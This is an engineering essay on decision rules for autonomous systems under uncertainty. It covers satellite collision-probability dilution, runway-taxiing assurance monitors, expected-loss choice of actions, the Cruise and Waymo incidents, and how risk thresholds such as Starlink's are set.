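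If the satellites are going to collide and both ellipsoids contain the true positions, the ellipsoids must be at least that close. The rule can therefore miss a collision only when an ellipsoid fails to contain its satellite, which limits the share of missed collisions to 0.227%. Worse data make the ellipsoids larger, which leads to more action. If there is time, that action can be collecting more tracking data to shrink the ellipsoids instead of maneuvering at once.

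Morris and colleagues describe a related rule based on a test by Elkantassi and Davison. The test assumes a direct hit and computes how often measurement error alone would produce an estimated miss at least as large as the observed one. This p-value is $e^{-D^2/2S^2}$ when the uncertainty is equal in both directions. The operator dismisses the encounter only if the p-value is very small. The approximate collision probability is the same p-value multiplied by $R^2/2S^2$, a factor that depends only on the objects' size and the quality of the data. Dilution comes entirely from that factor. With the p-value alone, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 detects 99.99% of direct hits at any level of uncertainty.

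These rules require many more maneuvers. Hejduk and colleagues examined about 11,000 encounters of 12 NASA spacecraft in 2017 and 2018. Among those with diluted probabilities, 33 still had a probability above 1 in 10,000 one day before the closest approach. A rule requiring action whenever a 95% uncertainty ellipse touched the disk would have applied in 335. Morris's team cites a preliminary estimate that the p-value rule, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, would require about eight times as many maneuvers as now. They add that a threshold of 0.1 or higher could still match the present rule's average detection rate.

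A less demanding proposal from Alfano keeps the estimated miss distance $D$ fixed and shrinks the uncertainty until the probability reaches its maximum. In the same NASA data, this would have required action in 75 encounters instead of 33. But for equal uncertainty in both directions, the maximum is about $R^2/(eD^2)$, which exceeds 1 in 10,000 only if $D$ is less than about $61R$. With poor data, the estimate will often be larger than that even when the objects will collide. At $S=100R$, the rule would detect only about 17% of direct hits, compared with none using the unadjusted probability.

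### What the theorem does not show

The theorem is easy to overread because almost any distribution gives a tiny region a tiny probability, and most tiny regions are of no practical interest. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, accept the result but are not alarmed merely because affected statements exist. They found the worst effects when the quantity of interest is a nonlinear function of several unknowns, as the miss distance is. *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023) calls the theorem "only an existence result," because it does not identify which statements are affected. Balch's team likewise tells analysts to check case by case.

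Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, dispute that dilution is a paradox. Two given objects either will collide or won't, so the true probability is one or zero, and $P_c$ is an estimate of it that naturally changes with the quality of the data. They do find this estimate biased downward, because random errors tend to make the estimated distance larger than the true one. They would rather estimate the miss distance itself, with a confidence interval, and consider acting if the distance may be below a safety limit.

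They also identify a hidden assumption in the formula. Calculating $P_c$ with Bayes' rule requires a starting distribution for the passing point, and the formula treats every point in an infinite plane as equally likely. This amounts to a prior belief that the objects will pass infinitely far apart. Many Bayesians would blame that assumption instead of probability itself. The statistician Gelman (2015) complains that probabilities from such supposedly uninformative starting distributions "tend to be too strong." Ryan Martin, one of the theorem's authors, agrees in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2019) that anyone with genuine prior information should use it.

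A realistic starting distribution would help only partly. With useless data, the computed risk would move toward the ordinary collision rate for such encounters instead of toward zero, but that rate may still be far below the threshold. The rate is also hard to estimate because the data contain few very close passes. When Morris and colleagues tried to fit a distribution to the Hubble telescope's encounters, the fit was so poor that they suspected an error in their own implementation.

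The best Bayesian defense is that a diluted probability can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose that passing points are spread evenly over a disk of radius $1{,}000R$, so that one encounter in a million is a collision, and that $S=100R$. About one in 50,000 of the encounters given a probability of 1 in 50,000 then ends in a collision, as calibration requires. But no computed probability exceeds 1 in 20,000, so a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would miss every collision. Calibration concerns all the encounters given the same probability, while the theorem concerns what happens when the danger is real, so a well-calibrated probability can still be useless as an alarm.

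Even then, not maneuvering may be the right decision. A risk of 1 in 20,000 may be too small to justify a maneuver, and moving a satellite by 100 m achieves little if its position relative to the debris is uncertain by a kilometer. More tracking would be more useful than either choice. Decision theory can thus justify not maneuvering, but it gives no reason to call the encounter safe.

Researchers also disagree about which alternative is free of false confidence. In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) simulated two objects that barely collide, with a true distance of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2. As the noise grew, the standard method gave increasing confidence in a miss. Their own method builds a distribution directly for the distance so that its confidence intervals have the right error rates. It gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only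 5% of the simulated data sets. In one example with an estimated distance of 5, it gave 22% confidence in a collision, compared with about 5% for the standard method.

In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) replied that this method still fails for other statements, such as that the distance is either below 1.5 or above 2.5 when it is really 2. But they conceded that satellite operators only need to know whether the distance is below a limit, and the method works for that question.

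### What operators do with poorly tracked objects

Hejduk and colleagues sort satellite encounters by whether the collision probability is above the threshold and whether it is diluted, meaning lowered by poor data. A high probability indicates risk whether or not it is diluted. A low probability indicates safety only if the data are good, and otherwise means "no conclusion." Even then, they recommend leaving the satellite where it is, as they do for any other low probability.

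Some argue that an avoidance maneuver needs positive evidence because it interrupts the mission and has risks of its own, such as a stuck thruster. They also point to untracked debris. When they made this argument, the catalog held about 22,000 of an estimated 500,000 objects large enough to destroy a typical spacecraft, so operators already accepted about 95% of the collision risk without seeing it. They argue that a new radar that reveals small objects with very uncertain orbits doesn't make space more dangerous, so it shouldn't oblige anyone to dodge them.

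The comparison with untracked debris is only partly convincing, because being unable to reduce one risk doesn't justify ignoring another that operators can reduce. The burden of extra maneuvers is a better argument, but that burden varies by satellite. Morris's team, which includes two of the same authors, suggests that a known detection rate could justify it for large constellations that maneuver automatically.

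Under NASA's procedure, Hejduk's team recommends a maneuver only when the collision probability is high, the tracking data are good enough to act on, and space weather is sufficiently stable. The current edition of the agency's best-practices handbook, NASA (2026), advises against using two-line elements, a common format for orbital data, to assess collisions because they are not accurate enough.

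### An unfamiliar image on the runway

The geometry is more favorable for the taxiing aircraft than for a satellite. The satellite's harmful region is a small disk, and spreading the distribution takes probability out of it. The aircraft violates its assurance property anywhere more than 2 m from the centerline, so spreading its distribution usually increases the probability of a violation. With bell-shaped errors, the probability of being beyond the limit changes as follows.

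| Standard deviation of position error | Estimate on the centerline | Estimate 3 m off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.006% | 98% |
| 1 m | 5% | 84% |
| 2 m | 32% | 70% |
| 5 m | 69% | 74% |

An aircraft that seems well placed thus looks riskier as its information gets worse, as it should. But this depends on the safety property being checked. An obstacle on the runway is a small region, like a satellite. Suppose the aircraft will hit a parked vehicle if its path passes within 3 m of the vehicle's center, and the estimated path runs straight through that center. The computed probability of a collision is 99.7% if the estimate has a standard deviation of 1 m, 24% if it is 10 m, and 8% if it is 30 m. A trigger threshold of 10% would stop the aircraft in the first two cases but let it continue in the third, where its information is worst.

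A limit similar to the $71R$ limit applies to the 2 m property. In the nine-interval model by Asaadi and colleagues, the risk under complete ignorance is 22%, which is below the 30% trigger threshold.

The distribution can widen and trigger an alarm only if the software detects that its information is poor. Otherwise it can stay narrow around a wrong position. This is another reason to flatten the distribution when a detector flags an unfamiliar image, and to pass the flag separately to the contingency manager so that the manager can distinguish "probably safe" from "no conclusion".

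An equivalent of the ellipsoid rule would let the aircraft continue only if a confidence interval for its position lies entirely within the limit. With an estimate 0.5 m to the right and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the 95% interval runs from 0.5 m left to 1.5 m right, so the aircraft can continue. If the standard deviation doubles, the interval extends to 2.5 m right and the aircraft should slow down or stop. NASA's default for satellites is to do nothing when the data support no conclusion. An aircraft on the ground can usually stop safely and with little disruption, so slowing down or stopping makes more sense as its default.

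### Degrade the data and see which way the risk moves

Engineers can test any assurance measure for this fault using recordings for which they know the aircraft's true position, including some where it was beyond the limit or heading for an obstacle. They blur the images, remove frames or add noise, then recompute the risk. The aircraft's recorded path stays the same, so any change in the computed risk comes from the poorer information.

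Some decline in the risk figure is acceptable. When the estimate is 3 m off the line, worse data reduce the probability of a violation from 98% to about 70%, which is still well above a 30% trigger threshold. The measure fails the test if the risk figure drops below the threshold while the recorded situation is unsafe, as happened with the parked vehicle.

Engineers should also increase the stated uncertainty directly, without changing the images, and find the highest risk that the measure can report at each level of uncertainty. If that maximum is below the alarm threshold, no observation can trigger the alarm at that level, and the software needs a separate rule for poor data. If the reported risk responds properly to greater stated uncertainty but stays low when the images are blurred, the software is failing to recognize that the images are bad. Even if the software passes both tests,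 engineers need to compare its probabilities with observed outcomes to check that they are calibrated.

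## Choosing the mitigation action by expected loss

To choose an action, the contingency manager needs estimates of how likely the harm is, how much each action would reduce that risk, and what losses the action itself could cause. Two taxiing aircraft can have the same chance of leaving the runway and still need different actions. On an empty runway, an unnecessary stop delays the aircraft by a minute or two. If another aircraft is about to land, the same stop may force its crew to abandon the landing.

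### The ladder of actions

Engineers usually rank the options from least to most disruptive. For a ground vehicle, the order is continuing, slowing, then stopping. Changing course and handing over control to a backup or a person rank differently on different machines. A satellite cannot stop, so it has few options between doing nothing and changing course.

*Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, by Neogi, Young and Dill, describes a small NASA drone that can hover, return to its launch point, land at the nearest prepared site, land at the nearest unprepared site, or land immediately. Onboard software chooses among these actions using a lookup table that engineers fill in before the flight. One monitor, built to a higher standard than the rest, takes priority. If it gives an early warning, for example of a no-fly zone ahead, the drone hovers until the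 operator decides what to do. If it gives an urgent alert, the drone lands immediately. When there is no urgent alert, the software selects the action using estimates of the likelihood and severity of harm. It also checks that the autopilot, in its current state, can carry out the command.

A lookup table is easy to test. The NASA team identified more than 90,000 possible test cases, narrowed them to 92 distinct failure cases, and ran all 92. But the table contains only its designers' final choices, so a reader cannot tell how much extra risk they accepted to avoid an unnecessary landing.

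### Two designs for the taxiing aircraft

Asaadi and colleagues worked with a contingency manager that chose between stopping, slowing and continuing by combining thresholds on the assurance measure with its simple model of excursions. The thresholds came from engineering judgment, and the team left a more principled method of choosing for future work.

Collins Aerospace built a different system for the same task, with the commands NORMAL, SLOW and HALT. Cofer describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's position without using the neural network. The preferred one adds up GPS velocity readings. The second finds the painted centerline with conventional image processing. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and also corrects the GPS monitor's position. The third adds up acceleration measurements and serves as a last resort. Each monitor computes a confidence value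 for its estimate, and the software continually selects the monitor with the highest value. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps decide when the aircraft can resume after slowing or halting.

The contingency manager can trigger SLOW or HALT based on either the aircraft's current position or the position where it would stop if it braked. To test the design, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and used to taxi the aircraft at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and used at noon. The monitors intervened in time to keep the aircraft safe. These were demonstrations, so they do not establish how often the system would miss a danger or stop unnecessarily.

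Asaadi's team combines all the evidence into a probability. Selecting one monitor instead is simpler to verify, but a monitor that reports too much confidence in a wrong estimate can be selected. The last resort also becomes inaccurate quickly. If the measured sideways acceleration is wrong by a constant 0.01 m/s² (an illustrative figure), the position error is 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 2 m after 20.

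### What slowing buys

With the delay and braking assumed earlier, slowing from 10 m/s to 5 m/s shortens the aircraft's stopping distance from 30 m to less than 9 m. Cofer adds that slowing allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' uncertainty to fall, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops. At half the speed, the camera also takes twice as many images per meter of runway.

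This second benefit depends on useful information arriving. Suppose the GPS and vision monitors have both failed and the aircraft is relying on acceleration measurements. Over the next 100 m, the error in the example above grows to 0.5 m at 10 m/s but to 2 m at 5 m/s, because the slower aircraft takes twice as long. Stopping is then better than flying slowly.

### The expected-loss rule

Let $p$ be the probability of an excursion if the aircraft carries on unchanged, and $L$ the loss if one happens. Action $a$ costs $C_a$ whether or not there was any danger, and removes a share $r_a$ of the risk. Its expected loss is

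$$C_a+(1-r_a)\,pL,$$

and the rule is to choose the action for which this is lowest. The units don't matter as long as they are the same throughout.

For illustration, suppose an excursion carries a loss of 1,000 and has probability $p$ if the system continues. Slowing carries a loss of 20 and removes 70% of the risk, and stopping carries a loss of 100 and removes 98%. The expected losses are then $1000p$ for continuing, $20+300p$ for slowing and $100+20p$ for stopping.

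| Probability of an excursion | Continue | Slow | Stop | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 23 | 100 | Continue |
| 5% | 50 | 35 | 101 | Slow |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 104 | Slow |
| 40% | 400 | 140 | 108 | Stop |

The best action changes where two of the expected losses are equal. Setting $1000p=20+300p$ gives 2.9%, where slowing starts, and setting $20+300p=100+20p$ gives 28.6%, where stopping starts. In general, it pays to move from action 1 to the more drastic action 2 when

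$$p>\frac{C_2-C_1}{(r_2-r_1)L}.$$

If the first action is simply to continue, it has no cost and removes no risk, so the rule for a system with only one mitigation action is to act when

$$p>\frac{C}{rL}.$$

An aircraft that could only continue or stop should therefore stop at 100/980, or 10.2%. Being able to slow down raises that threshold to 28.6%, because slowing already removes most of the risk, and stopping costs 80 more to remove the remaining 28 percentage points. If slowing cost more than about 71, either continuing or stopping would always have a lower expected loss.

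Suppose another aircraft is landing, and stopping has a loss of 250. The switch from slowing to stopping then moves to 230/280, or about 82%. This assumes that slowing still has a loss of 20, which is doubtful because a slow aircraft also occupies the runway for longer. If slowing had a loss of 100, the switch to slowing would come at 14% and the switch to stopping at 54%. Turning off at the next exit might be better than slowing or stopping.

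### Which probability and which risk

The $p$ in these formulas is the probability of an excursion, whereas the assurance measure concerns crossing the 2 m limit. Asaadi's team considered the property violated when the chance of a crossing reached 30%. If one crossing in ten ended on the grass, the chance of an excursion at that threshold would be 3%, which is just enough to justify slowing with the illustrative losses.

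The probability must also assume that the system takes no mitigation action. Asaadi and colleagues built and tested their model with simulations of taxiing at constant speed, which suits this purpose. A model trained on runs in which a monitor often braked would underestimate the risk, because its estimates would already include the benefit of braking.

The share $r$ changes too. As an aircraft drifts toward the edge of the runway, $p$ rises, but braking prevents less of the harm. If braking could lower the probability of an excursion by only 5%, a stop that incurs a loss of 100 would never be worthwhile under the formula, even if an excursion were certain. That is wrong if slower excursions do less damage, so engineers should define $r$ as the share of the expected harm that the action removes, including by making an accident less severe.

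Neogi and colleagues use the term assurance efficacy for the reduction in risk that a mitigation achieves, compared with the same system without it. In the notation above, this is $rpL$. They are wary of quantifying it because estimates for systems still at the concept stage are hard to validate. They also warn against adding up reductions across different hazards. The action with the larger total reduction could be the wrong choice if most of that reduction comes from a nonfatal hazard, while the other action would make a potentially fatal accident less serious.

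The total is misleading only if the loss assigned to a death is too small, so the method depends on a number that engineers may be unable to agree on. Neogi's team prefers to call some pairs of actions incomparable, for example when one makes a hazard less likely and the other makes it less severe. This avoids false precision but leaves the drone without a way to choose between those actions.

### Deciding again a moment later

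The rule so far treats each decision as final, although the aircraft can slow now and stop later. At an excursion probability of 30%, the expected loss is 106 for stopping at once and 110 for slowing, so the aircraft stops under this rule.

But suppose that the next image after slowing will be much clearer. It has a one-in-three chance of raising the probability to 80% and a two-in-three chance of lowering it to 5%. (The average is still 30%, as it must be.) At 80% the aircraft should stop, with a further expected loss of 116. At 5% it should stay slow, with a further loss of 15. The total is

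$$20+\tfrac13\times116+\tfrac23\times15\approx69,$$

which is well below 106. If the next image could settle the question completely, stopping immediately would be best only above 80%.

These figures assume that the aircraft can brake just as effectively after waiting. If a later stop removed only 70% of the risk, it would be no better than staying slow. Waiting to learn more would then have no value, and the switching point would return to 28.6%.

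The general form of this calculation is a partially observable Markov decision process. It has hidden states, such as the true offset, and a set of actions. For each action, it specifies the probabilities of moving between states, the probabilities of each observation, and the losses. The software cannot see the state, so it decides from its current probability distribution over the states, called the belief $b$. If $g(b,a)$ is the expected loss during the next step, the lowest achievable loss over $n$ steps is

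$$V_n(b)=\min_a\Bigl[g(b,a)+\sum_o \Pr(o\mid b,a)\,V_{n-1}(b_{a,o})\Bigr],$$

where $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after taking action $a$ and observing $o$. The sum is what the simpler rule leaves out. It gives credit to an action, such as slowing, that leads to better information.

The taxiing network already computes the belief, but its transition table describes an aircraft at constant speed. A decision process would need another table for slowing and another for braking. It would also need a model of the images that accounts for errors that repeat from one image to the next. Otherwise it would overestimate how much waiting for more images would improve the belief, and the aircraft would stop too late. Exact solutions quickly become impractical because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so engineers would normally compute an approximate policy in advance.

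### Supervisory risk control of ships

Ships have longer to decide and more settings to choose from. *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022) adds a controller above the ordinary navigation and engine controls. It chooses the active machinery, the control mode and the target speed, but doesn't steer the ship.

The design starts with System Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis that identifies how control decisions can lead to accidents, including correct commands given at the wrong time. The researchers turned the results into a Bayesian network that updates its risk estimate as conditions change. The controller weighs that risk against operating costs. Running extra machinery may use more fuel but leave the ship with power after a breakdown. In a case study, the controller selected the best combination of machinery, mode and speed as conditions changed along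 a route.

"Best" means best according to the risk model and its costs, so the result shows that the method can balance those costs, not that real ships would have fewer accidents. In *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023) went on to present a method for both designing and verifying such controllers.

The underwater vehicle in *A Bayesian Approach to Supervisory Risk Control of AUVs*, which follows the underside of sea ice, instead maximizes the value of the mission while keeping the predicted risk below a fixed limit. This rule can select a different action than minimizing expected loss would. With the illustrative numbers for the taxiing aircraft and an excursion probability of 5%, slowing has the lowest expected loss but leaves a risk equivalent to a 1.5% chance of an excursion. A limit of 1% would rule out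 slowing and require a stop.

### When the fallback is the weak part

Better detection helps only if the system can take an adequate action. Tsai and Hariri's driving simulations provide evidence of this. When their monitor rejects a command because of its predicted consequences, a fallback controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

Looking ahead made a large difference. A monitor that checked only the current state of the mission detected 41% of the faults and triggered the fallback about 30 times per run, yet the car completed no more missions than with no monitor. The predictive monitor raised the success rate, detecting 59% of the faults and triggering the fallback only about five times per run. Extending the prediction from one step to four raised the success rate from 52% to 72% and cut fallbacks by two thirds, but extending it to eight added almost nothing. In a smaller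 test with a learned driving controller, adding the predictive monitor raised the success rate from 28% to 75%.

The fallback was active in all 30 remaining failures but did not prevent them. The car was in dense traffic in 21 of them, and detection was late or absent in nine. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the car needs stronger recovery maneuvers and the ability to plan a new route. In terms of the expected-loss rule, $r$ was too small. A more sensitive monitor would do little to raise $r$ unless it gave the fallback more time.

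### A pullover with a person beneath the car

A mitigation action can also cause harm. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled toward the side of the road with her underneath.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the timing from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the maneuver was already under way. The car stopped early only because its software detected a slipping wheel. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

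According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software used features such as the point of impact and the apparent severity to choose between pulling over and staying put. It wrongly classified this collision as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. Industry engineers call the intended result a minimal risk condition, but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash, not necessarily the least risky option available.

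The action that suits the most likely explanation may not minimize expected loss. Suppose that the loss from staying put is 10 higher than from pulling over if nobody is under the car, because the car blocks traffic, and that the loss from pulling over is 10,000 higher if somebody is. The car should then pull over only if the probability of a person underneath is below about 0.1%. Being 99% sure of a side collision would not be enough to justify pulling over. The taxi had been tracking a pedestrian and lost track of her at the moment of impact, which was good reason to doubt its classification. Koopman argues that it should have needed approval from remote staff before moving.

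Cruise estimated that this fault could again cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 recalled vehicles drove 100 miles a day (another illustrative figure), the fleet would cover that distance in about three and a half months to three years. Cruise updated the software and said that the car would have remained stationary with the new version.

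### When a whole fleet waits

Waiting for a person to confirm an action can also be unsafe. On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected almost a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog and some of the delays added to congestion.

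Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that confirmation requests far exceeded the usual volume from about 5 p.m., and that some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so it overstates the effect of the confirmation requests.

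The harm extended to people outside the cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a halted Waymo that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another that blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but cautions that the cars' effects are hard to separate from the outage's. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, which ended new rides but did not clear the cars already on the road.

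The loss from making a car wait for staff depends on how many others are waiting. A rule that evaluates each car separately misses this and will select a short wait, because it does little harm to one car. If staff can answer ten requests a minute and twelve arrive (illustrative figures), 60 cars are waiting after half an hour and the newest request takes six minutes to answer. Cars can also trap each other. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law and policy, noted in a comment that some of the taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

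Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need to ask less often. An airport with many self-taxiing aircraft could face the same problem, because low sun could make several aircraft that use the same network stop at once. The loss that the contingency manager assigns to stopping should therefore depend on how many aircraft have already stopped.

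## Setting the threshold when losses cannot be priced

The expected-loss rule needs a numerical value for the harm, but engineers may never agree on one for a death or for a satellite mission cut short by lack of fuel. They still need a trigger threshold. Some choose one and state their reasons, while others derive it from an accepted level of risk or accepted error rates.

### The 30% rule

Asaadi and colleagues used judgment to set a 30% threshold for the aircraft's chance of being more than 2 m from the centerline. They and their industrial partners weighed the risk of leaving the runway against the nuisance of stopping too often, using cautious assumptions about the aircraft's behavior.

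The people who know the aircraft best chose the threshold and said what they were weighing, which is a reasonable start. But a 30% threshold still implies how much worse an excursion is than a stop, and nobody has to defend that ratio because nobody has written it down. If one crossing in ten ends on the grass and stopping removes 98% of the harm, the threshold makes sense when an excursion is about 34 times as bad as a stop. If only one crossing in a hundred ends on the grass, the ratio is about 340.

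The threshold does not determine the error rates either. In the team's simulations, the 30% rule made no errors in three of the test conditions. In clear weather at 11:45 a.m., it missed 20% of the moments when the aircraft was beyond the limit and raised false alarms in 2% of the safe ones. Under the overcast midday sky, false alarms were the main problem. An airport also cannot use the 30% threshold to predict how many excursions will occur in a year, since that depends on how often aircraft come close to the threshold.

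### Sharing out a risk budget

A target level of safety is the highest accepted probability of a harmful event per unit of operation. Denney and Pai give the example of one runway excursion in a million taxi operations. Engineers can divide this target among hazards, operating conditions and safeguards.

Suppose that hidden centerline markings get half of the budget, or 5 in 10 million, and that they occur in 5% of taxis. The barriers against them can all fail together in at most one in 100,000 such taxis. If emergency braking fails 0.4% of the time, independently of the barriers before it, those earlier barriers can fail together at most 0.25% of the time.

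It is easy to make a mistake when sharing the budget among operating conditions. Denney and Pai suppose that 10% of taxis take place at dusk on a wet runway, and they convert the target for these taxis to one excursion in 100,000. But a million taxis include 100,000 of this kind, so this one condition could use up the entire budget, and the other 900,000 taxis would have to produce no excursions at all. If condition $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of all taxis and has an excursion probability $q_i$, the system meets the target only if

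$$\sum_i w_i q_i \le 10^{-6}.$$

Giving the dusk taxis half of the budget would set their limit at 5 in a million. Denney and Pai's estimate for such taxis, 16 in a million, exceeds both limits, so their example illustrates the method but does not meet the target.

The last step is to divide by the number of exposures. Suppose that a system leaves $N$ situations a year alone because each has a risk below the threshold $T$, and that it acts in $M$ others, with an average risk $\rho$ remaining after each action. The expected number of accidents is then at most

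$$NT+M\rho,$$

and this has to fit within the yearly budget.

Suppose a satellite fleet has 10,000 encounters a year, each with a collision probability just under the maneuver threshold of 1 in 10,000. The fleet never maneuvers, so the expected number of collisions is about one a year, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. If the threshold were 3 in 10 million and every encounter were just under it, the expected number would be about 0.003 a year. Most real encounters are far below the threshold, so the true figures are lower. Even so, a threshold that suits one satellite may be much too high for a fleet of thousands.

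For the taxiing aircraft, this division gives a threshold too strict to use. If engineers divide a limit of one excursion per million taxis among the 180 two-second periods of a six-minute taxi, the allowed chance of an excursion in each period is 5.6 in a billion. They could never collect enough images to check a camera-based model at that level. The threshold is so strict because the division treats every period as if its risk were just below the threshold.

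Engineers can set a more practical threshold if they know how often the risk gets that high. If one crossing in ten ends on the grass, the 30% rule lets an aircraft continue with an excursion risk of just under 3%. Doing so once in every 30,000 taxis would use up the whole budget, so the rule can meet the target only if such moments are rarer than that.

### Starlink's thresholds

The satellite industry's usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 is also a judgment. AIAA's *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* (2026), which SpaceX and three other operators signed, justifies it as an acceptable balance between the need to act and tolerable false alarms. But the paper also considers consequences, and recommends that operators consider acting at a lower probability, such as 1 in 100,000, if a collision would probably create more than 50 fragments.

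SpaceX uses a far lower threshold for Starlink, its network of more than 10,000 internet satellites. In a July filing with the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) stated that the satellites maneuver when the collision probability exceeds 3 in 10 million. Criteria based on the predicted miss distance also trigger maneuvers. From December 2025 to May 2026, the satellites made 207,152 maneuvers, an annual rate of about 36 per first-generation satellite and 46 per second-generation satellite.

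SpaceX reached this threshold in steps. Its threshold was previously 1 in 100,000, according to Space Explored (2022), and Space Intel Report gives an early count of 2,219 maneuvers in six months at that level. The later counts below come from *SpaceX Starlink satellites made 50,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the past 6 months* (Pultarova, 2024), *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (Advanced Television, 2025), and *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026).

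| Six months ending | Maneuvers | Change in threshold |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 25,299 | |
| November 2023 | about 25,000 | |
| May 2024 | nearly 50,000 | Lowered to 1 in a million |
| November 2024 | 50,666 | |
| May 2025 | 144,404 | Lowered again |
| November 2025 | 148,696 | |
| May 2026 | 207,152 | |

The two sharpest jumps in maneuver counts came when SpaceX lowered the threshold, so the counts are a poor guide to how dangerous these orbits have become. De Selding gives this caution about the second jump in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics, estimated that the old threshold would have led to about 25,000 maneuvers in the six months to May 2024, which would mean the change caused roughly half of that period's total. Lewis also predicted that Starlink would make 80,000 maneuvers per half-year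 by 2027. Starlink passed that figure within a year, after SpaceX had lowered the threshold again.

### What the last maneuver buys

If the computed probabilities are right and each maneuver removes all of the risk, SpaceX has to make an average of about 3.3 million maneuvers at exactly its threshold of 3 in 10 million to avert one collision. At the industry norm, the figure is 10,000. At the latest pace, 3.3 million maneuvers would take eight years.

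This is the marginal figure, which applies to the least useful maneuvers. The average number of maneuvers per collision avoided is lower if most maneuvers respond to higher probabilities, but maneuvers triggered by miss distance alone could raise it. Under the expected-loss formula, the threshold is right if the loss from a collision is about 3.3 million times the loss from a maneuver. If a maneuver cost $100 in fuel and lost service (an illustrative figure), a collision would have to cost about $330 million. That is far more than one mass-produced satellite is worth, but the debris could endanger thousands of others.

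The low threshold also gives some protection against probability dilution. When the position uncertainty is 100 times the two objects' combined radius, the low threshold detects more than 99% of direct hits, while the industry norm detects none.

SpaceX describes the policy as costly but appropriate for an operator with so many satellites. It complains that other operators make the work harder by publishing no predicted paths for their satellites, or paths with unrealistically small error estimates. Apart from cases covered by agreements, SpaceX counted fewer than 20 maneuvers by other satellites to avoid its own in those six months. *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (Sayers, 2026) reports that Michael Nicolls, the company's vice president for Starlink, called on operators worldwide to share their data.

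Lewis, who told Pultarova (2026) that SpaceX is "doing an excellent job," still expects a collision involving a working Starlink satellite. Lewis estimates that each maneuver leaves a collision risk of about 1 in a million and that Starlink could make its millionth maneuver as early as June 2027. The remaining risks would then add up to about one expected collision.

That estimate is hard to reconcile with the current threshold of 3 in 10 million, because a satellite with a remaining risk of 1 in a million should maneuver again. If every maneuver brought the risk below the threshold, a million maneuvers would leave less than 0.3 expected collisions. But Lewis is still right that a limit on the risk of each encounter does not cap the total risk when the number of encounters keeps growing. Viasat, a rival satellite operator, argues that regulators should judge a constellation's total risk over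 its lifetime in orbit, which amounts to setting a risk budget.

Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, worries instead about unnecessary maneuvers. He told Pultarova (2024) that unpredictable air drag makes the forecasts so uncertain that satellites often use up fuel "dodging ghosts". False alarms can also affect other operators. A study that Pultarova cites found that each maneuver makes forecasts of the satellite's path less accurate for several days, with errors of up to 40 km.

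One fleet's maneuver can invalidate another fleet's forecast and provoke a second maneuver. Partly for this reason, Oktenli (2026) argues in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* that crossing a threshold should not by itself authorize a satellite to move. DLR's *Collision avoidance* notes that many organizations still leave the decision to analysts on call around the clock. Starlink makes more than 1,100 maneuvers a day, too many for analysts to decide. Oktenli accepts that software should make small, reversible adjustments on its own, but would narrow its authority when data are old or models give conflicting results.

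### Two budgets for a landing aircraft

The International Civil Aviation Organization's standards for landing aircraft by satellite navigation set separate budgets for dangers that the system misses and for guidance that it interrupts. For a Category I approach, in which the pilots must see the runway before descending below about 60 m, the integrity budget allows the position error to exceed a set alert limit without a timely warning in at most 2 of 10 million approaches. The continuity budget allows an unexpected loss of guidance with a probability of up to 8 in a million in any 15 seconds. False alarms count toward the continuity budget because they force the crew to abandon the approach.

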